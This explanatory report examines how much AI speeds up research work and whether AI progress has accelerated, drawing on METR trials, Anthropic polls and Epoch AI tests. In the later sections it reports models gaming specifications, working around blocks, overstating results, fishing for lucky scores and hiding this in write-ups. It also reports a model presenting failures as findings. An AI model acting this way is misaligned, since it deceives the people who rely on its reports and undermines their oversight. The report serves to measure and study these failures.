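The lower figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI has made faster. The higher one is too high because it counts as saved 20 hours that the engineer would never have spent. Under METR's assumptions about how useful the two kinds of work are together, the engineer's output has become about 2.2 times as valuable. The gain in value always falls between the other two figures if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks sensibly. METR acknowledges that in practice they may do neither.

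The time AI saves on a task can be very different from the value it adds. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. That implies an enormous uplift, but nobody would have given a person four years to do it. The fixes were still worth having, and the gain is their value minus the value of whatever else the engineer could have done in the time the fixes took.

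METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people take on only because AI has made them quick to do, and that add much less value than the time saved would suggest. These tasks can inflate almost any measure based on current work, including lines of code and people's own estimates of their speed.

### What researchers report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on even without AI, which should exclude tasks they took on only because AI was available. But respondents may have thought of their current tasks anyway, as METR suspects people do in Anthropic's surveys. Anthropic finds large gains plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower than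 the poll suggested, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

The poll was at least larger than the surveys Anthropic had reported for two earlier models, which had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) had criticized the company's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, objecting to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, mainly because of other evidence, that the risk from automated research was very low at the time.

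Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains later in the year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls from October in which staff voted with emoji on the company's chat system. The average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR, which had spent several weeks examining the company's data, treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two polls also don't show that uplift tripled between March and October, because the March figure is a median and the October figure is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up. Being faster at one's current work also differs from producing more on projects one would have done anyway.

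Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, to try to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about value in three ways, for example how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One would expect lower answers about value than about speed if people had moved toward tasks that AI makes quicker.

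Even the answers about value may be too high. METR recruited largely through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public results that METR could check, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

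METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew that earlier METR research had found people overestimating how much AI helped them. This may have made their answers more accurate, or it may have made them too cautious. Their work may also differ from that of the other groups. METR weakly favors the explanation that their answers were more accurate.

Respondents estimated that AI made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first randomized trial, which was running at the time, found that AI was slowing experienced developers down. The trial involved different people and measured time rather than value, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason to treat the respondents' estimate of 2 times for March 2026 with caution.

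### More code without more finished software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies the effect of AI coding tools at ordinary companies using work records rather than people's opinions. The records came from an analytics company and covered 718 firms and about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. Because the firms adopted the tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare how a firm changed after adoption with how other firms changed over the same months. This works only if the firms would have changed in similar ways without the tools. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because approval and security checks delayed some firms more than others, for reasons that had little to do with how fast they were growing.

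After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The amount of finished work, such as completed features or fixes that had gone into use, showed no statistically significant rise, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton checked whether each finished item had become bigger and found no sign of that.

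The extra code was held up in review, where reviewers took longer, left more comments and asked for revisions more often. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a similar pattern in data from Faros AI, which tracks software teams. In May 2026, Faros AI's panel of 22,000 developers still showed individual gains, but review time, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster than those gains.

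These results don't transfer directly to a frontier AI company. Chen and Stratton measured when a firm adopted agents, not how much each engineer used them, so people who barely used them lower the average. Researchers can also write code for a single experiment, which probably needs less review than a bank's payment system because no customer will run it. But Anthropic ran into a review bottleneck too, and counts of merged code can't measure how much of the extra code led to better models.

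### Randomized trials

METR ran the first of its randomized trials between February and June 2025, with tools that are now several generations old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each on average. After they defined each task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. The developers then recorded how long each task took. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, wordier code or smaller pull requests couldn't be mistaken for higher productivity.

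Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists and machine-learning experts had also expected large time savings. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, many of them specific to this setting. The developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, and those projects had high standards. Becker and colleagues cautioned that the result didn't mean AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help.

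The 19% figure is now out of date, and its confidence interval was already wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened matters more for interpreting later surveys. Inexperience may explain some of it, since fewer than half of the developers had used the main coding tool before. That explanation fits Anthropic's staff much less well, because they use agents all day. But agents also make time harder to judge, because people often work on something else while an agent runs.

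The choice of tasks may also have affected the first trial. One participant described in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do them without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended work on new software, where AI might have helped more.

This became a serious problem in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Among those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast. Among the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%. Both estimates were compatible with no effect.

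METR thinks these figures are probably too low. The trial missed many of the people and tasks for which AI made the biggest difference. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

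An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated what the speed-up might have been with a different mix of tasks and developers. Its estimates ranged from 5% to 25%, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall. The analysis deliberately used assumptions that favored high speed-ups, so even if the experiment had included more of the missing kinds of tasks and developers it modeled, it probably would not have found that the tools of that period doubled developers' speed. The analysis can't rule out that some developers who refused to take part were gaining far more than anyone who did.

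METR decided that it could no longer rely on this design. If people won't work without AI, a trial that requires them to do so will lose the heaviest users first, and the problem gets worse as the tools get better. As an alternative, METR ran a small pilot that gave everyone the same task instead of letting them choose their own. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) gave participants eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI.

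With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same goal, so nobody could raise the figure by choosing easier tasks or writing more lines. But the pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show the full benefit of using AI. The task, making a script faster, also suits AI unusually well because an agent can run the script, time it and try again, while much research has no such quick and reliable score. The pilot counted hours of active human work, so the result doesn't show how much sooner a whole project would finish.

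### A plausible range

No published trial has compared working with late-2026 models to working without AI, so an estimate for the frontier companies has to combine trials of older tools with evidence that probably exaggerates the speedup. METR's second trial suggests that late-2025 tools made experienced open-source developers perhaps 1.0 to 1.2 times as fast, though the true speedup was probably somewhat higher. The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 poll was 4 times, which Anthropic itself considers too high.

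Kwa's formula helps narrow the range of possible uplift for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. If Claude's code was 1.8 times as wordy as human code and researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the uplift would have been about 1.6. If Claude's code was no wordier than human code, coding had taken half of their time and AI also made their other work 1.3 times as productive, it would have been about 3.2. More extreme assumptions could give a figure outside this range, but METR's survey gives some independent support for the lower half. An uplift of roughly 1.5 to 3 times in the value of a researcher's or engineer's work is therefore a reasonable estimate for that period, with 2 to 2.5 most likely. OpenAI hasn't published the data needed for a similar calculation, but its use of agents had grown enough that a comparable uplift wouldn't be surprising.

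The figure has probably risen since then. Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6 shows that a newer model can still save people a lot of time on a well-defined task. But multiplying the earlier estimate by 1.8 would be a mistake, because the pilot covered only one task, which suited AI well. For ordinary software companies, the evidence through March 2026 supports a much smaller gain, at most 12% more finished work after they adopted agents.

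## What AI can do in research without people

The uplift estimates describe people working with AI. In 2026, Anthropic and several outside groups tested what AI can do alone by giving models a problem, leaving them to work and then checking the results. When a task has a clear score, the tests largely support the common claim that models can now carry out research and people contribute only research taste. The claim gives models too much credit on whole projects, where they also make mistakes in carrying out the work and sometimes overstate what they achieved.

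### Tasks with a clear score

Anthropic repeats a small research exercise with each model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again, but the result must pass a fixed set of correctness tests. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time the model achieves.

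Anthropic found that earlier runs of this test had used different processors, which distorted the timings, so in June 2026 it repeated them all on one kind of processor. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, gives the corrected averages. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, made the code about 4 times as fast, which takes a skilled person four to eight hours. The speedup was about 16 times for Opus 4.5, 61 times for Mythos Preview and 69.61 times for Mythos 5.

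Anthropic warns against treating such figures as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. A 70-fold speed-up is possible only if more than 98% of the original running time was avoidable. Engineers at a frontier company have a strong reason to remove such waste before they start an expensive training run.

The result also doesn't mean that Mythos 5 is seventeen times as good as a person. In a similar test with low-level chip code, Anthropic equates a 4-fold speed-up with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. A person with a few more days might therefore get far beyond a 4-fold speed-up on the training task too. Comparing the models with each other is more useful, since they all started from the same code.

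Newer models haven't always scored higher. Opus 4.8 averaged 32.64, compared with 50.67 for the older Opus 4.7, because it typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, having decided that the result was good enough. A supervisor could have told it to continue. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7.

Some larger tasks also have a known result to check the work against. A port of Claude to AMD's chips took three days, and anyone doing a port can test it by comparing the model's behavior on the new chips and the old ones. Similarly, reproduced research can be checked against the published results. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

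Models are also starting to bring new ideas to such tasks. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule of an existing solution, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable 5 introduced new ideas. As the post's title indicates, Fable 5 was also unusually good at specification gaming, which means meeting a task's literal requirements while defeating its purpose.

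### A safety problem solved by agents

Anthropic's most impressive example of independent AI research is an April 2026 project in which people set the problem and Claude agents designed every experiment. The project addressed a problem in AI safety, which is that people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the work being supervised. Researchers can study a version of this problem now by training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, some of which are wrong, and measuring how much of its ability the strong model still shows. They compare its score with a floor, which is the weak model's own score, and a ceiling, which is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would close half the gap.

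Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

The agents had about ten times as many hours as two people work in an ordinary week, so the comparison favors them a little, but at $22.50 an hour a frontier company can easily afford the extra time. A more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. Agents that can test many variations against one score may find a method that works mainly for the models and data they test it on. Even a 97% score doesn't show that the method works elsewhere, which a researcher would want to know before building on it.

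### Choosing the next step

Research taste is hard to test because it can take months to learn whether a decision was good. Anthropic tested it on small decisions instead. It reviewed records from January to March 2026 of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. From these it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

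Anthropic compared its models' suggestions with researchers' choices at moments when the researcher had chosen badly, which made the choices easier to beat. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was winning 64% of the time. In the same test at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

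The 20% figure is reassuring about the judge, since a judge biased toward Claude's suggestions would have favored them at these moments too. It is less encouraging about the models' taste. Anthropic gives the figure for its models in general, but if it applies to Mythos Preview, that model would win half of all comparisons only if researchers chose badly about two-thirds of the time, which seems unlikely for experienced people.

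Still, a model that can often identify a better next step when a researcher has chosen a poor one is useful as a second opinion. But it is hard to know when to follow its advice, and a researcher who always did would abandon many good ideas along with the bad ones. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that a person had already decided was worth doing. Choosing what to investigate is a bigger decision, and models have had much less practice at it.

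### Mistakes in everyday work

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic looked at 886 everyday internal uses of a nearly final version. It had Claude search them for mistakes, including ones a competent employee wouldn't make, and sort these into groups. In 41 uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping.

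One of the 41 happened while Claude was monitoring a new software release. Claude reported that the release was healthy, with "no error signal at all", but it had searched for only one kind of error. About 77,000 errors of another kind were accumulating under different names. After the problem became clear, Claude undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. It also blamed the release for an alert that went off several minutes before the release began. Checking the timestamps would have ruled that out.

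In another case, Claude was helping a user look for faults in a new system for storing passwords and other credentials. It wrote that credentials with the same name could get mixed up, so one customer's requests might go through with another's credentials. Claude had opened a session to test this but done nothing in it. When the user asked whether there was proof, Claude checked and found the session was empty.

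Anthropic chose its examples partly for their severity, and a typical session went better. In one session that an automated grader scored near the median, a researcher wanted to steer a model's behavior in a new direction. Claude read the existing code, built the tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results. It also fixed a broken grader and recovered when another agent it was using stopped running.

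Occasional mistakes like these are tolerable when someone is reading along, and in both of the bad examples the user's questions helped to expose the mistake. An unsupervised project would consist of many such sessions. If each session independently had a 41-in-886 chance of containing an unverified guess, a project of 50 sessions would have about a nine-in-ten chance of containing at least one. Some of those guesses would be right, and later sessions might correct others, but a single wrong guess can misdirect the rest of the project.

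Avoiding these mistakes takes ordinary care more than research taste, since anyone can look at a timestamp or run a test before reporting its result. People therefore contribute this care as well as good judgment, and for now they often have to do the checking themselves.

### Whole research projects

A harder test is to give agents a research question and ask for a finished paper. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering without help but made no substantial progress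 on the research questions.

*别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese reprint of a Nature report, gives more detail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of computing for each paper. The two research questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network. The agents ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors, and they caught their own fabrications. But they settled on a hypothesis too early, and when a method failed, they didn't go back but kept narrowing their conclusions until these no longer meant much. They also left much of their time and computing budget unused.

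Kapoor and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to check whether the failures were specific to Opus 4.8, the model that stopped too soon in Anthropic's speed-up test, and saw the same kinds of failure. Some outside experts thought that software with tighter controls on the agents would solve part of the problem. Two projects are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on a paper that approaches their question differently. But they know the subject far better than a busy conference reviewer does, and the scores were so low that the result was probably not close.

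Epoch AI set a similar challenge with a more objective measure of success. It gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, to invent a better post-training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that human researchers had recently published and these models had never seen. With SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

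Only GPT-5.6 Sol made any improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one got a good score by chance, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from during training). Its write-up mentioned the extra runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. A developer who relied on these write-ups could have spent a lot of money scaling up a useless method.

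Fable 5 fell short of the SDPO paper's results even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also fell short, though they seem to have memorized the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. These results are the best evidence that models lack more than research taste, because they fell short even with a good idea to work from. CORE-Bench is much easier because the system receives working code, whereas here the models had to turn a description into a working method.

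The comparison with SDPO is a little unfair, because people know about SDPO only because it succeeded, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. A fairer test would give people the same 3,000 hours of chip time and count how often they came up with something as good. The models' lack of a discovery might then seem less serious, but their reports would still be misleading.

Other tests had similar results. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR gave it an open-ended research task and saw it focus on poor measures of success. FrontierML, a benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, gives agents 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 machine-learning research challenges. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported in November that all five models tested fell below the target.

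### The newest models at real work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models could replace its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results against the standards it sets for employees, with 100% meaning it could safely leave the task to AI. The highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

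This doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision. The models may also have earned their points on the easier parts, since they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities.

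The same GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, according to the newsletter Latent Space. A computer can check the answers to such problems but not the conclusions of a pilot experiment, where a model can get every calculation right and still misunderstand what the experiment measured.

In November, Epoch AI repeated its test with six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important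 findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that would have to review its own research.

Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't train frontier models, so some of its tasks, such as graphic design, matter little here. Planning a study and interpreting a pilot experiment are much closer to what an AI company's researchers do.

The newest models remain very uneven. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including recursive self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, yet Epoch AI wouldn't trust the same model with a staff member's tasks. AI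 can now produce original results. But a physicist who poses an open problem has already decided what counts as a solution, and much of AI research consists of working out what would count as one.

### How fast the gap is closing

AI can now do much of the coding, debugging and running of experiments with little help, and it can raise a score on a fixed metric more than most people could in the same time. People still choose the problems and decide which results to believe. Models are unreliable at noticing during the work that an approach has failed or that an experiment doesn't answer the question, so a person has to check.

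AI gained on people fastest in work where a computer can check the answer. In the speed-up test, Claude went from roughly matching a skilled person's first few hours of work to far exceeding it in 13 months. Success on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though Claude judged the results. Claude's judgment about next steps improved more slowly, by 13 points in about five months, and only at moments when people had chosen badly.

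Progress on realistic work is harder to measure. Claude's average score on Epoch AI's test rose 17 points from Fable 5.1 in the October report to Fable 5.2 in the November report, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra. Two rounds a few weeks apart are too few to establish a trend. No one has yet repeated Kapoor's study or the SDPO test with Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which might do considerably better. Owen and Bye describe progress as "exceptionally fast" and believe that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

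Epoch AI now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work. It dropped the task from its test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as models reach the standard for each. Research findings will probably take longer, because anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, but it may take another experiment to discover that a finding is wrong.

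## Whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

If better AI were speeding up the development of the next models, the best models should be improving faster than they used to. Checking this requires a measure that works across several generations of models, and a single test rarely does, because the best models soon answer nearly everything on it correctly. Researchers mostly rely on three measures: an index that combines many tests, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and how well a model predicts text. Progress on each has sped up at some point since 2024, but not all at the same time, and the earliest speedup came before AI agents were good enough to have caused it.

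### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates models on a single scale even if they took different tests. The method comes from education, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then:

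1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model should get 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Benchmarks of the same difficulty can have different slopes. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by fitting them to the known scores. Overlapping tests can then link a 2023 model to a 2026 model even if they share no test.

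Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scaled all other scores to match, so the scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The best score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model in September 2024.

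Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether this change was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted the performance of later models. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and for other models did best across the index and two other measures. Several curves that keep bending upwards also did well, so the data don't rule out continuing acceleration.

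All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works especially well. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on that kind of task. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

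The public index shows no second acceleration through August 2026. Fable 5 set the record in June with 162.5, and no model in the data had beaten it by the end of August, when the trend line had reached 165. That shortfall is well within the normal scatter around the trend. The data stop before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and the index is too imprecise to show a recent change clearly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate.

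Developers can also train their models to do well on the tests that count toward the index, which would make it rise faster than the models' real ability. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself, which prevents companies from reporting only their best results but not from training for those tests.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, called AECI, which can include models Anthropic hasn't released. The two indexes agree fairly well. Mythos 5 scored 161.29 on Anthropic's index, and Fable 5, a more restricted version of Mythos 5, scored 162.48 on Epoch AI's.

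In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and that progress had not accelerated since. Mythos Preview scored 158.91 in April, and Mythos 5 scored 2.38 points higher about two months later. That is a rate of roughly 14 points a year, no faster than the industry had been moving since 2024. A one-time jump also made sense because Mythos was a new family of models larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. Moving to a larger model raises ability, but the next version doesn't get that same increase again.

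Two models were not enough to settle the question. If progress had doubled to 28 points a year, Mythos 5 should have gained nearly 5 points instead of 2.4, a difference smaller than the uncertainty about either model's score.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in the autumn, it estimated that progress had reached at least 1.5 times the earlier pace. The estimate was about 1.7 times in a later system card for a Haiku model, and including more internal models raised it to about 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged trend, although the public models alone could still fit that pattern.

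The twofold estimate for Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

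The same data can support a lower estimate of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. METR drew a single steeper line from October 2025, which treats part of the jump as a lasting change in pace. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a test for a twofold acceleration.

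The choice of dates can also distort the slope. Companies have models for weeks or months before releasing them. If a graph plots older models by release date and recent ones by the date the company first had them, the recent trend will look steeper even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

### The length of tasks a model can complete

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours of human work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people as they attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI agent try each task six times. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

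From 2019 to early 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. Among more recent models, it has doubled about every four months. That raises the yearly increase from a factor of about 3.3 to a factor of about 8.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but that doesn't mean it could work alone for that long or do whatever a person does in that time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, because an experienced employee who knows the project would often be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did substantially worse when METR had their work judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test, which fits the failures on whole research projects described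 earlier.

A more basic problem by 2026 was that METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. It needs enough of these to find the task length at which a model fails half the time. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview, METR warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Past that point, a few successes or failures on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot. New tasks are expensive because a skilled person may have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

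The time horizon is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but it can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026, the period that matters most for the feedback loop. METR acknowledged this difficulty in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities have also become harder to measure, and it uses other modeling methods alongside the time horizon.

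### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, and it doesn't depend on tests that models can outgrow. During pretraining, a model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

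In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss (prediction error) of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add compute and data, would predict a slowdown. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the calculation and discussed what further data would help to interpret the change.

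The sevenfold figure is high partly because the earlier rate was low. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a lot during that time, from 126 to 153 on Epoch AI's index, but most of the improvement came from reasoning and other post-training. After such a long stall in loss, a return to normal progress would look like a large acceleration.

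The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for a model to predict, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so loss per piece could stay flat while the model improves. The change might make the stall look worse than it was, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

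The biggest limitation is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this point when publishing Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4, 2026. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these examples, with scores from Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
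|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. At Anthropic, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI and Anthropic can't be ranked against each other by loss, because each tests its models on its own code, but their trends can be compared.

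### Where the measures agree and conflict

The index and the time horizon agree closely about 2024. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, a rise of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, which is what METR found for recent models. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures depend heavily on programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. If developers became much better at training for such tasks, both measures would rise faster than general ability.

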